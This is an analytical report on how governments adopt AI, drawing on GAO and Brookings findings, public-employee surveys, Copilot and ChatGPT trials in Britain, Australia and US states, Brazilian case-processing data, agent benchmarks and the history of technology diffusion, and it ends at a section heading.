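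GAO also found that agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from these purchases. OMB requires agencies to add these lessons to a shared repository, but Collins reports that internal policies at the General Services Administration, Defense, Homeland Security and VA hindered this. Those four are among the government's largest buyers of technology. Unless they start keeping records, forecasters in 2030 will have no better evidence about the cost of AI projects than they have now.

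Other delays come from rules written for software that seldom changes. A security authorisation typically covers a system as it stood on the day of the assessment, and a major change can require a new authorisation. An agency that wants to survey the public about an AI service may need OMB's approval, which takes six to nine months, according to Brookings. In GAO's 2025 report on generative AI, officials at 10 of 12 agencies said that existing federal policies, such as those on data privacy, could hinder adoption.

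Spending figures add little information about the agencies in the inventory. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, found 1,743 new contracts between September 2023 and March 2026 whose descriptions mentioned AI. The government had committed $7.2 billion under them, more than ten times the $675 million committed under the previous batch. The newer batch covers about 30 months and the older one about 20, so the monthly rate rose roughly sevenfold. The new contracts could be worth up to $91.8 billion if agencies place every order the contracts allow, but agencies have so far committed less than 8% of that.

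Defense accounts for 98.9% of that potential contract value and is exempt from the inventory, so the two records barely overlap. The inventory lists thousands of civilian projects with almost no information on cost, while the contract data cover mostly military purchases and reveal little about use. A search for contracts that mention AI would also miss AI features included in ordinary office software licences. The Department of Health and Human Services reports the most use cases of any agency, but its AI contracts had a potential value of only $138 million.

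### Safeguards on paper

Agencies must label a use case "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. There were 445 such cases in 2025, 215 of them at VA. For deployed cases, agencies must report whether they have tested the system, assessed its effects, arranged an independent review, trained its operators and set up a way to appeal. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact cases lacked some of this information, counting safeguards that agencies described as in progress as missing.

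A blank answer does not always mean a missing safeguard, and at least at VA, some of the 85% was unfinished paperwork. VA left the question about potential impacts blank for 94 deployed cases, compared with eight at all other agencies combined. According to Das and colleagues, after the April 2026 deadline for putting the safeguards in place, VA completed its answers for most of its cases and moved the others into categories that no longer required answers. Readers of the public file could not tell which blanks were unfinished paperwork and which were missing safeguards.

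Few high-impact AI systems have an established appeal process, even after allowing for the reporting rules. AI Analytics counted 16 out of 445, but agencies only had to answer for deployed systems, of which there were about 227. At most about 7% of those had one. In another 34 cases agencies answered that an appeal did not apply, in some of them because the law ruled it out. Appeals matter for forecasting harm because individual challenges exposed Robodebt's illegality and the Horizon faults, and problems in a system that nobody can contest will probably take longer to detect.

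Those 227 systems could become the denominator that the inquiries lack. If later audits found that five of them had done serious harm, the rate would be about 2%. But agencies decide for themselves which systems are high-impact. Of 272 linked cases that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 44 fell outside the high-impact category in 2025. Some agencies had to justify such a change in writing, and all 32 of the Justice Department's justifications in the 2025 file used the same sentence. Two offices in that department listed the same tool, which estimates a prisoner's risk of reoffending, and only one called it high-impact. A count of harmful high-impact systems would therefore miss any that agencies had moved out of the category.

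### Who checks the output

The safeguards require trained staff, but Das and colleagues found that only 18% of deployed high-impact cases had an established training programme for the people who act on the output. Every Justice entry described training as in progress, and every VA entry left the question blank.

The Pentagon office that has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022 is short of staff too. In October 2026, GAO reported that the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Civilian agencies have cut back on recruiting. By Brookings' count, they advertised 318 technical jobs requiring AI skills in 2024, but only 160 full-time ones between the start of 2025 and March 2026. Many of the specialists hired in 2024 were still on probation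 when the administration began cutting staff in early 2025, which made them easier to dismiss, though nobody has published how many left.

These numbers make it more credible that human review is "untenable," as the Agriculture Department official said. The official proposed letting AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, do the work and report back, with minimal access to other systems and continuous monitoring of their networks. Will reports that an adviser at Customs and Border Protection argued at the same conference for keeping people in the loop. Both were speaking mainly about security, where monitoring can work well. Monitoring would catch an agent that tried to reach a forbidden server but not one that misread a date in a veteran's medical file.

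## What surveys of public employees show

Inventories list the AI that agencies have bought or built, so they miss an official who pastes a letter into a chatbot without telling anyone. Surveys of employees can count such people. In March 2025 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, asked 3,362 public sector workers in ten countries whether they used AI and whether their organisations had adopted it. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, November 2026) reports that individual use was well ahead of organisational adoption in every region.

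| Region | Respondents | Have used generative AI at work | Say their organisation has adopted AI | Smallest possible share of users without an adopting employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 999 | 55% | 36% | 35% |
| US | 950 | 70% | 32% | 54% |
| EU (seven countries) | 568 | 65% | 19% | 71% |
| South Africa | 845 | 84% | Just over 50% | About 40% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. Even if every American respondent in an adopting organisation used generative AI, they would account for only 32 of the 70 percentage points. The other 38 points, or at least 54% of users, must come from people who thought their employer had not adopted AI. Some may have been mistaken, since a teacher, for example, may not know what the school district has licensed.

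In Britain, 61% of respondents had used AI of any kind, but 36% said their organisation had adopted it. Education staff account for about half of this gap. They made up 29% of the British sample, and 70% of them had used AI, while 27% said their organisation had adopted it. The gap was much smaller among British respondents in legislation and governance (51% and 42%), whose work is probably closer to that of a large ministry. But it was wide for the same group in the US (68% and 31%) and the EU (57% and 16%). Each of these three legislation and governance groups had only about 50 to 90 people.

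### How much the panel overstates

The researchers recruited respondents through Prolific, a website that paid them about £1.20 for a seven-minute questionnaire. Such people are probably more comfortable with new software than the average public employee. Of the sample, 64% were under 40, and the researchers did not weight the answers to match the real workforce. They asked every question in English, including in Poland and Italy. Across the sample, 74% had used some kind of AI, but only 63% still did.

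Gallup polling suggests that these problems are serious in the US. *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector* (Makridis) reports that 28% of US public employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in mid-2024, and 43% did in late 2025. Linear interpolation gives about 36% for March 2025, roughly half the Turing figure of 70%. Former users explain only a little of the difference, because removing them in the same proportion as in the whole sample would lower the Turing figure to about 60%.

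Gallup's figures also suggest that fewer people are using AI before their employers adopt it. In public bodies that had adopted AI, 78% to 88% of employees used it, depending on whether managers supported it. If a third of public employees worked in such bodies and 80% of them used AI, they would account for about 27 of the 43 percentage points of use. The other 16 points, or nearly two-fifths of users, would come from organisations that had not adopted it. This estimate is rough because the one-third adoption rate comes from the Turing survey. If the rate were 40%, the share of users in organisations that had not adopted AI would fall to about a quarter. These estimates suggest that use without the employer's involvement is still common but is no longer the main way American public employees use AI.

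The surveys measure growth in British use more reliably than its level. *Generative AI is already widespread in the Public Sector* (Bright, Enock and colleagues, 2024), an earlier Turing survey, found that 22% of 938 workers were using generative AI in November 2023. It also recruited through Prolific, so both surveys should have a similar bias towards keen users. However, the earlier survey left former users out of its figure and covered only health, emergency services, social work, schools and universities. Removing former users from the later survey's 55% gives about 47%, which would still mean that use had more than doubled in 16 months.

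Some answers may be wrong. Only 8% of British respondents in 2025 said they knew of their government's framework for using generative AI, published 14 months earlier. But 9% of American respondents also said they knew of the British framework, which is hard to believe.

### Newer figures from federal agencies

The most obvious source of newer figures on federal staff is gone. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's personnel agency, cancelled its annual Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey (FEVS) in August 2025. In July 2026 its director told agencies to survey their own staff from then on (Kupor, 2026, *Annual Employee Survey Administration Requirements*). Federal News Network's *OPM seeks to decentralize, revise governmentwide federal employee survey* (2026) reported that OPM proposed cutting the required questions from 16 to 10, mostly about leadership and job satisfaction.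 In November, Government Executive's *OPM formally ends FEVS in favor of agency-specific surveys* (2026) reported the survey's formal end. Agencies can still ask about AI, but each can word the question differently, which would make the answers hard to combine.

In OPM's *Time for a Check-up*, Kupor writes that more than 80% of respondents to a survey of the agency's staff used AI in some capacity for their jobs. Since 56% of staff replied, the share among all staff could be anywhere from about 45%, if no nonrespondents used AI, to nearly 90%, if all of them did. OPM had also invested heavily in AI, so its staff are unlikely to be typical of public employees.

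The Pentagon has given far more people access to AI, though its figures come from officials and cover a single platform. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, which offers commercial models to service members, civilian staff and contractors. The number of people using generative AI in the department rose from about 80,000 before the launch to 1.5 million, or about 43% of staff, by June 2026, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*. GenAI.mil reached more than a million people in about an eighth of the 3.9 years that the average public IT project in McKinsey's data took. The comparison is unequal because the models already existed and the Pentagon did not have to move old records into them. Still, it is strong evidence that a very large bureaucracy can provide a general-purpose tool within months.

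Later counts of GenAI.mil users conflict. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) gave a total of almost 1.7 million in early July. On 22 September a senior official still said that 1.7 million of 3 million personnel had ever used the platform, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). In the same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure higher than the official's total for the platform's first nine months. One of the two September figures must be wrong, and the official may have been repeating the July total.

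The more useful number for a forecaster is the official's estimate that about 500,000 people used generative AI nearly every day. That is 17% of the 3 million, compared with the 16% of all US employees who used AI daily in August 2026, according to Gallup's tracker. The Pentagon's staff had built 100,000 AI agents by April, but that count doesn't show how many are still running or what they do. In September the Pentagon's chief AI officer said the department was still working out how to fit agents into its workflows and that he was worried about a shortage of computing power.

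### Email first, the public last

More than 70% of the generative AI users in the Turing survey wrote emails with it, and over half used it to read and edit documents or to write and review reports. Workers in social welfare and housing, who used it least overall, often used it for meeting minutes. Direct work with the public was the least common use in every profession. Pentagon officials also favour a paperwork example, praising the platform for drafting reports to Congress.

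Whether faster paperwork speeds up a public service depends on what is slowing the service down. Suppose a benefits claim takes 100 days and staff work on it for two of them. If the other 98 days are spent waiting for hospital records, a tool that halves the staff's work saves one day. If the claim is waiting for a free caseworker, the saving can be much larger, because each caseworker can get through more claims. VA's backlog of claims waiting for evidence is partly a queue for staff, which an email tool helps with, and partly a queue for documents, which it does little to shorten.

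About 80% of users told the Turing researchers that generative AI had made them more productive, and 67% said it freed up time for more creative or enjoyable work. These are opinions, and trials, covered next, are better suited to measuring time saved. The survey is more useful on how expectations and duties changed. Overall, 29% of users said more was now expected of them, but South Africa raises that average because more than half of users there agreed, compared with fewer than 20% in the UK, the EU and the US. About 40% of users in those three regions said AI had changed the scope of their daily work. If employers had built AI into official processes, more of them would probably have raised their targets.

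AI can affect the public even when employees rarely use it in direct work with them. A caseworker who asks a chatbot to summarise a claimant's medical file is doing document work, but the summary may determine the outcome of the claim. The employer may have no record that the chatbot was used. More than half of all respondents said that they lacked enough guidance on using AI, and frontline workers knew less about the rules than other staff. Individual use can therefore cause some of the harm that a forecaster would expect only after integration.

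### Whether size or government slows adoption

Data on large firms can help show whether slow organisational adoption is peculiar to government. The US Census Bureau surveys about 1.2 million businesses, asking each one every 12 weeks whether it has used AI in the previous two weeks. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six surveys up to early October 2026. On average, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees had used AI, compared with 33.5% of those with 100 to 249 and between 21% and 24% of every group with fewer than 50. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) also shows adoption rising with firm size in a separate survey.

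Part of this pattern arises because a firm with more departments has more chances to answer yes. If each department independently has a 5% chance of using AI, a firm with one department will answer yes 5% of the time, and a firm with ten will answer yes 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%, of the time. The larger firm looks eight times as advanced, although its departments are no more likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 57% of the firms using AI had it in three or fewer business functions. Large size evidently doesn't prevent a firm from starting to use AI, but these figures don't measure how fast AI then spreads inside it.

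The question's wording matters even more than size. In September 2025, about 12% of the largest firms said they used AI "in producing goods or services". The Bureau then broadened the question to any business function, and by February 2026 about 30% said yes. Joining the two series would make adoption appear to more than double in five months. Following an executive order, the question has asked about "Super Intelligence" since 19 October 2026, so the next figures may not be comparable either.

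The working paper also weights firms by their number of employees, which brings its estimates closer to the Turing figures. Between November 2025 and January 2026, firms that employed 32% of workers used AI in a business function. The same share of American public employees told the Turing researchers in March 2025 that their organisation had adopted it. The match is partly luck, since the Prolific panel probably overstates adoption and the dates are months apart, but there is no sign here that government is far behind business as a whole.

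Government looks slow to adopt AI compared with firms that do similar work. Very large firms in information, finance and professional services had AI adoption rates of 60% to 70% on the employment-weighted measure. In Gallup's late-2025 poll, 40% of finance employees used AI several times a week, compared with 21% in the public sector. Public employees were also less likely than private ones to say their organisation had a clear AI strategy (37% against 53%). Government does a lot of office work, which suits AI well, so a public sector that only matches the average firm is using AI less than its mix of jobs would predict.

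Firms' short-term plans have been a fairly good guide to what they did. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve found that adoption was in line with that by the end of June. Just over 20% expected to use it in the first half of 2026, and the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put use at 19.8% in early May. Federal agencies' dates for replacing old systems have been much less accurate, but it is easier to start using a tool on schedule than to replace a system on schedule.

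### An early sign of integration or a substitute for it

Staff who use AI before their employers adopt it could speed up adoption by learning what the tools can do, asking for better ones and telling their managers which procedures to change. In the Turing survey, 77% of supervisors used generative AI, against 62% of their staff, so many of the people best placed to change procedures already know the tools. If early users do speed up adoption, widespread individual use in 2025 predicts integration a few years later.

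But individual use could also reduce the pressure on organisations to change. If caseworkers can clear their inboxes with a free chatbot, their managers have less reason to spend years rebuilding the claims process. The Turing data fit this reading a little better, because individual use and organisational adoption do not rise together. Britain has the lowest use of the four regions but the second-highest organisational adoption. Education has one of the highest rates of use of any profession, but fewer than 40% of its respondents said their organisation had adopted AI.

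Evidence from firms also shows that individual use can spread without much else changing. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. One explanation, quoted by McGraw (2026) in *Half of Employed American Adults Now Use AI on the Job*, is that many organisations have yet to redesign their workflows around AI. But under the first reading we would also expect little change at this point, since most of this use is less than three years old.

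To tell the readings apart, researchers would have to follow the same organisations over time and check whether those with heavy individual use integrate AI sooner. The Census Bureau could do this for firms, because its AI supplement recorded whether workers used AI in their tasks and its regular survey covers the same firms for up to a year. No equivalent data exist for governments. Until someone does this research, a forecaster should treat high individual use as weak evidence that integration is near.

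### Staff who resist

Employees may also have reasons to welcome a chatbot but oppose integration. Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) argues that the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team Elon Musk led in early 2025, made federal staff more reluctant to adopt AI by tying it to job cuts. The federal workforce shrank by about 250,000, and some employees came to see AI as a threat to their jobs. Those whose cooperation a project needed may have delayed it or quietly blocked pilots. Staff could also outlast the technologists pushing for change, many of whom the government had hired on fixed terms.

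Brookings bases this on interviews with current and former government technologists and says only that staff "may have" resisted. People whose projects stalled could be inclined to blame their colleagues. Morale was low, though. The Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit, opened its own poll to all federal employees in late 2025 and found an engagement score of 32 out of 100 (*Survey Finds Trump Administration Failing to Effectively Manage Government*). Angry employees may have been more likely to take part, and low morale has many causes besides AI.

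Gallup's figure for AI use among public employees rose from 28% to 43% over the period that includes the cuts, though it covers state and local staff as well as federal ones. This doesn't refute Brookings, because resistance would show up in stalled pilots and not in how many people use a chatbot. The Census working paper gives staff some grounds for resisting pilots while using chatbots themselves. Only 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced employment, but reductions were more common where firms had put AI into more of their functions. After controlling for that wider deployment, the paper found no significant link between workers' own use of AI and job cuts.

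Kupor has told OPM's staff that the aim is to do more without hiring, not to make further cuts. If Brookings is right, agencies whose staff believe such assurances should put a larger share of their pilots into service than agencies that made the deepest cuts. The yearly inventories could provide a rough test of this if agencies keep the same project identifiers each year.

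## What trials of AI tools in public offices measured

About 80% of the generative AI users in the Turing survey felt more productive. Several governments have tried to quantify this by giving staff an AI tool for a few months and asking how much time it saved. The average reported savings range from 19 to 95 minutes a day, but one British department found no robust evidence that its staff had become more productive. These results conflict less than they seem to, because time saved, the quality of a finished task and a department's output are different quantities.

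### The main trials

The largest trial was in Britain, where 20,000 staff in 12 public organisations had access to Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams, from 30 September to 31 December 2024 (Government Digital Service, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, 2025). The trial had no control group. Near the end, 7,115 people answered a survey that asked them to choose a range for the time Copilot saved them each day. The researchers took the middle of each range, counted "more than an hour" as 60 minutes, and calculated an average of 26 minutes. If the other 12,885 people had saved nothing, the average for everyone with a licence would be about 9 minutes. Some of them surely did save time, so the average of everyone's own estimates probably lies between 9 and 26 minutes.

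Two of the participating departments published their own evaluations. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) has the strongest design of the evaluations described here, because it surveyed 2,535 staff without licences as well as 1,716 with them. After adjusting for grade, job type, enthusiasm for AI and other characteristics, the department estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day. But managers had given licences to volunteers and staff nominated by colleagues, and nobody had measured how long tasks took before the trial.

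It is also unclear whether the 19 minutes is a saving per task or per day. The department averaged the results for eight routine tasks, and the savings were largest for searching for information (26 minutes) and writing emails (25 minutes). Those two add up to 51 minutes, so 19 looks like an average per task. Multiplying it by eight, however, gives about two and a half hours a day, which is implausible. When the department asked users directly, 30% said they saved more than an hour, 33% between 30 and 60 minutes, and 27% less than 30. Those answers would come to about 37 minutes under the Government Digital Service's method. Differences between the two groups' jobs that the adjustments missed could explain part of the discrepancy.

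For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), the Department for Business and Trade asked staff to keep a diary for a week in November 2024. For each task, 300 people recorded how long it took with Copilot and guessed how long it would have taken without. The department then counted the time as lost if the user had thrown away Copilot's output or had done the task only because Copilot was available. Multiplying the corrected saving for each kind of task by the number of tasks gives a saving of about 24 minutes per person per working day. Without the corrections, the figure would be nearly an hour.

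Australia's trial began earlier, in January 2024, and ran for six months. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2024) covers about 5,765 licences at 56 agencies. Participants estimated that Copilot saved them up to an hour on summarising, first drafts and searches. However, only a third used it daily, and up to 7% said it added time to some activities.

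Pennsylvania gave ChatGPT Enterprise to 175 state employees between March 2024 and March 2025. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Lessons from Pennsylvania’s Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the 136 who gave feedback estimated that they used it for 35 minutes a day and saved 95 minutes. Taken literally, this means they did 130 minutes of work in 35, which is hard to reconcile with 48% of participants using ChatGPT only occasionally, unless the estimates refer only to days when they used it. All participants were volunteers, and the state warned that their experience does not predict how its whole workforce would fare. The NC Department of State Treasurer's *Lessons from NC Treasurer’s Office Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025) reports savings of 30 to more than 60 minutes a day, also based on surveys.

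| Trial | Period | Licences | Comparison group | Users' estimate of time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | Sept–Dec 2024 | 20,000 | None | 26 minutes a day |
| Department for Work and Pensions | Oct 2024–Mar 2025 | 3,549 | 2,535 randomly sampled non-users, but licences not allocated at random | 19 minutes a day, probably per task |
| Department for Business and Trade | Oct–Dec 2024 | 1,000 | 11 non-users, for interviews and observed tasks | About 24 minutes a day, calculated from diaries |
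| Digital Transformation Agency | Jan–June 2024 | 5,765 | None | Up to an hour on some tasks |
| Commonwealth of Pennsylvania | Mar 2024–Mar 2025 | 175 | None described | 95 minutes a day |

### How the results fit together

The Department for Business and Trade's diaries were consistent with the cross-government figure of 26 minutes saved, but the department found no robust evidence of higher productivity. Although its staff believed they had saved time, colleagues without licences had not noticed them getting more done. Measuring output was not a main aim of the trial, so the department collected little data on it, and its finding is weak evidence against a gain.

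Users' estimates may also be wrong. The department watched six Copilot users and five non-users do assigned tasks. An analyst who did not know who had used Copilot scored the results from 1 to 5.

| Task | Time with Copilot (min:sec) | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
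| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

People who used Copilot for data analysis reported in diaries that it saved 0.6 hours per task, after the corrections. But in the observed sessions, Copilot users took longer than non-users and made more mistakes. So few people did each task that one skilled Excel user could have changed the result, though the summarising gap is large enough to be worth testing again.

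People who answer surveys are probably not typical of licence holders. In the cross-government survey, 39% of respondents said they used Copilot several times a day, while Microsoft's usage data for the Department for Business and Trade show an average of just over one Copilot action per person per working day. That department assigned about 30% of its licences at random, which could have corrected for volunteers being keener than other staff. But the randomly chosen staff returned only 18% of the diaries, so they were about half as likely to respond as volunteers. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two groups, but that comparison covers only people who replied.

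The trials also measured harm poorly, because they recorded an error only if a user noticed it. In the Department for Business and Trade, 22% of participants who kept diaries had seen Copilot present false information as fact, and 43% had not. The 43% may have received accurate answers or missed the mistakes. In Australia, 61% of managers could not confidently recognise Copilot's output.

### From saved minutes to shorter queues

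A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament (2025) said the cross-government results came from "a robust methodology". The Government Digital Service was more cautious and wrote that it could not identify how staff had spent the time they saved. How they spent it matters because saved time shortens a queue only if someone uses it for the work that is holding the queue up.

Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims a week, decides 980 and has 10,000 waiting. Saving 26 minutes in a 7.4-hour day would let caseworkers do about 6% more. If they spent all of the saved time on claims, they would decide 1,041 a week and clear the backlog in nearly five years. If they spent half of it on claims, clearing the backlog would take about 18 years. If they spent a quarter, they would decide 995 a week and the backlog would keep growing. The effect on the backlog therefore depends on the share of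 saved time that goes to claims, which the trials did not measure.

The trials' reports suggest that staff used the time they saved in many ways. At the Department for Work and Pensions, 89% of users said they moved it to other tasks, such as project work and strategic planning, and around 60% said they used it to improve their work or plan ahead. Some staff at the Department for Business and Trade spent it on training or a lunchtime walk. These may be good uses, but they would not show up in a count of claims.

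Most of the evidence also comes from people who do not handle claims. The Department for Work and Pensions gave no licences to frontline staff such as those in Jobcentres. Service delivery staff make up about 25% of Australia's public service but supplied only about 5% of the survey responses, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix B*. The cross-government trial included caseworkers and other operational staff, who were among the most satisfied users, but it did not measure their queues.

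Saving staff time does not reduce payroll until managers cut posts, leave vacancies unfilled or reduce overtime. Across 20,000 people, 26 minutes a day equals the working time of about 1,170 full-time staff, but the saving comes in half-hour pieces spread over 12 organisations. The Australian Treasury estimated that a licence for a mid-level official would pay for itself if it freed 13 minutes a week for higher-value tasks, according to iTnews' *Treasury M365 Copilot review estimates 13-minute efficiency gain*. The trial averages are many times higher. But the estimate counts the value of an official's time, while the licence fee is cash, so the agency's spending rises unless it reduces some other cost.

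Some uses could save time that no survey of minutes saved would capture. Pennsylvania's IT suppliers had to comply with 93 policies that ran to more than 500 pages. Pilot participants used ChatGPT to help consolidate them into 34, so every later bidder has fewer rules to read. Consolidating policies is closer to integration than drafting an email is, because it changes the process for people who never use the tool.

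### Two Brazilian offices that measured processing time

Official records of how long cases take are better evidence about queues than users' estimates. Gomes (2026), in *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, used such records from two internal control offices in Brazil's Federal District. Staff took a 20-hour course, then used free versions of commercial chatbots, which the offices loaded with the relevant laws. Staff removed personal details before entering anything, and people reviewed every document before it went out.

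In the health department's office, which handles disciplinary cases, the average processing time fell 18%, from 17.9 days in 2023 to 14.7 in 2024. In the economic development department's office, it fell from 34 days in 2024 to 17 in 2025. The second office also handled 336 cases, up from 256, and wrote 122 technical reports, up from 66.

Neither case had a comparison group, and Gomes designed the method, taught the course and managed both offices. Gomes acknowledges that the new leadership and reorganised workflows arrived at the same time as the AI, and that the data cannot separate their effects. The argument for the method is that it worked in both offices, with different teams and subjects, without reducing the number of documents per case, but both offices also had the same new manager.

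The health office's gain could have come largely from a lighter workload, since its cases fell from 1,752 to 1,581, or by about 10%. When an office works near its limit, a small drop in demand can shorten waits dramatically. In the simplest model of a queue,

average time = 1 / (cases the office can handle per day − cases arriving per day)

An office that can handle 5 cases a day and receives 4.8 takes five days on average to complete a case, including waiting time. If arrivals fall to 4.3, the average drops to about a day and a half, although nobody is working any faster. Real offices don't follow this pattern exactly, but the health office's figures also suggest that waiting time mattered. The time taken for one type of information request fell from 22.8 days to 1.4, and a drafting tool cannot save three weeks on a document unless the request was spending most of that time waiting.

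Gomes also estimates that the health office could handle 352 more cases. The estimate counts every day a case spent in the office as a day of work, so it probably overstates the gain.

The economic development office is stronger evidence, because it got faster while handling 31% more cases. It wrote 6.8 technical reports a month in 2023, 5.5 in 2024 and 10.2 in 2025. The low 2024 baseline makes the gain look somewhat larger, since the rise is 85% from 2024 but about 50% from 2023. The office did improve, but the figures don't show how much of the improvement would have happened under a capable new manager without AI.

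A comparison group would help to answer that question:

effect = change in offices with the tool − change in offices without it

If processing times in similar offices fell by 10% in the same year, only about 8 points of the health office's 18% drop could be due to the method. The Federal District's case system already produces these statistics for individual units, so researchers could make the comparison with little extra work.

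A staggered trial would be better still. A tax authority or benefits agency could introduce the tool to its offices in random order over a year and compare the offices that had it with those still waiting. The random order would prevent the most enthusiastic managers from all going first. The agency would have to record decisions per week, waiting times and errors found on review, as well as ask staff how they felt.

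Agencies are making such trials harder to run by giving the tools to everyone. The Department for Work and Pensions gave all its staff the free version of Copilot in April 2025, nine months before it published its evaluation of the paid version. Massachusetts announced in February 2026 that ChatGPT would be available to the 40,000 people in its executive branch, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

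### Old models and missing tests

Every British, Australian and Pennsylvanian result above comes from software of 2024 or early 2025. Only the second Brazilian case extends through 2025. The evaluations usually name a product but not the model inside it. Microsoft released 60 updates to Copilot during the Australian trial and introduced AI agents partway through the British one, which the researchers left out. Models have improved greatly since then, so Copilot's poor results in Excel in 2024 are a weak guide to how a model would perform today. The difficulty of turning saved minutes into shorter queues is more likely to persist as long as people handle each case with AI's help, but an agent that completed whole cases would change that.

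Agencies choosing such an agent may look at benchmarks, standard sets of tasks with a scoring system. Developers can rerun a benchmark on each new model, whereas the Department for Work and Pensions took ten months after its trial ended to publish the results. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) checked whether existing benchmarks suit public bodies, using criteria they derived from research on public administration. Under these criteria, a benchmark should test connected steps of a process, use realistic tasks, cover work that public bodies do or that is subject to the same requirements, and report cost and fairness as well as accuracy. They examined more than 1,300 papers and found no benchmark that met all the criteria.

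Testing connected steps together matters because errors accumulate. If an agent handles each of five steps in a claim correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole claim right only 77% of the time. Scoring the steps separately would give 95%. Rystrøm and colleagues note that researchers who studied the Dutch benefits scandal and Michigan's MiDAS often blame the failures on too much attention to the decision itself and too little to the steps before and after it.

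An average can also hide a higher error rate for some groups. An agent that is right for 96% of claimants overall could be right for 97% of nine-tenths of them and for only 87% of the rest, who might be people with limited English or unusual work histories. Only 1.9% of the papers reported any measure of fairness, 20.7% reported cost, and just one paper reported both. Cost can differ between agents by orders of magnitude. Only eight benchmarks both tested a process and concerned the public sector, in areas such as court work, logistics and security.

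The exact counts are uncertain because Rystrøm and colleagues used a language model to classify the papers and checked it against their own reading of 54. The model classified too many benchmarks as testing a process, and it labelled 15% of the checked papers as relevant to the public sector, while the human readers labelled 24%. The conclusion that no benchmark meets every criterion is more reliable because so few report fairness. The search covered published research, so it would have missed tests that agencies or suppliers keep private.

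An agency could build a more relevant test by running an agent on its own closed claims, comparing the agent's decisions with the recorded outcomes, and measuring its cost per claim and its errors for different groups. The agency would need to recheck the old decisions first. In Michigan, reviewers reversed 44% of the fraud findings that investigators had handled, so an agent that matched the original files perfectly would have repeated those mistakes.

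## How earlier general-purpose technologies spread

Some forecasters compare AI with steam power, electricity and computers, which spread through whole economies and into many kinds of work. The histories of these technologies cover the decades over which a technology changes how organisations work, whereas a trial follows an office for a few months and a project database tracks a system only until it goes live. The histories show how long people took to get the technology and, separately, how long organisations took to rearrange their work around it.

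### How long technologies take to reach a country

The best-known estimates of how long countries take to adopt a technology after its invention come from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), which studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. It found an average of 45 years. The 2008 draft put the average at 47 years and the median at 35. About half of the countries took around a century to adopt steamships and railways but less than 15 years to adopt PCs and the internet.

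The adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. Comin and Hobijn inferred the arrival date from the shape of the growth in use. In their model, use grows quickly at first and then more slowly, so a country where growth is still slowing sharply must have started recently. By this method, steam and motor merchant ships arrived in the US in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. The amount of use does not affect the lag, so a country with a few ships can have a shorter lag than one with a large fleet. Nearly a third of the estimated arrival dates were more than ten years before the technology was invented, and Comin and Hobijn discarded them.

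In the 2008 draft, the average lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country was 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later. Comin and Hobijn noted that this trend cannot continue forever, and it can no longer hold. PCs, which they date to 1973, took about 14 years to arrive, so a linear trend would bring the lag to zero for anything invented after about 2005.

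Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the work to 31 technologies in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 working paper from the UN's intellectual property agency. They fitted a curve in which the lag shrinks by a percentage instead. Extending that curve to a technology invented in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, gives a lag of about eight years. Their separate curve for inventions since 1990 gives about a year and a half. But their data include only three inventions since 1990, all generations of mobile phone network, and the data for these measure how many people a network covers, not how many use it.

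Even a precise estimate of how long a technology takes to reach a country would be of little help in forecasting AI adoption by a benefits agency in a rich country. Chatbots reached most countries over the internet almost at once, and a forecaster needs to know what organisations do after that. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) separates a technology's arrival from how intensively a country uses it. Using the same approach, Fink and colleagues found that developing countries used technologies about 53% as intensively as rich ones. For inventions before 1990, developing countries were getting each new technology sooner but falling further behind in how much they used it.

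### Why factories waited for electricity to pay

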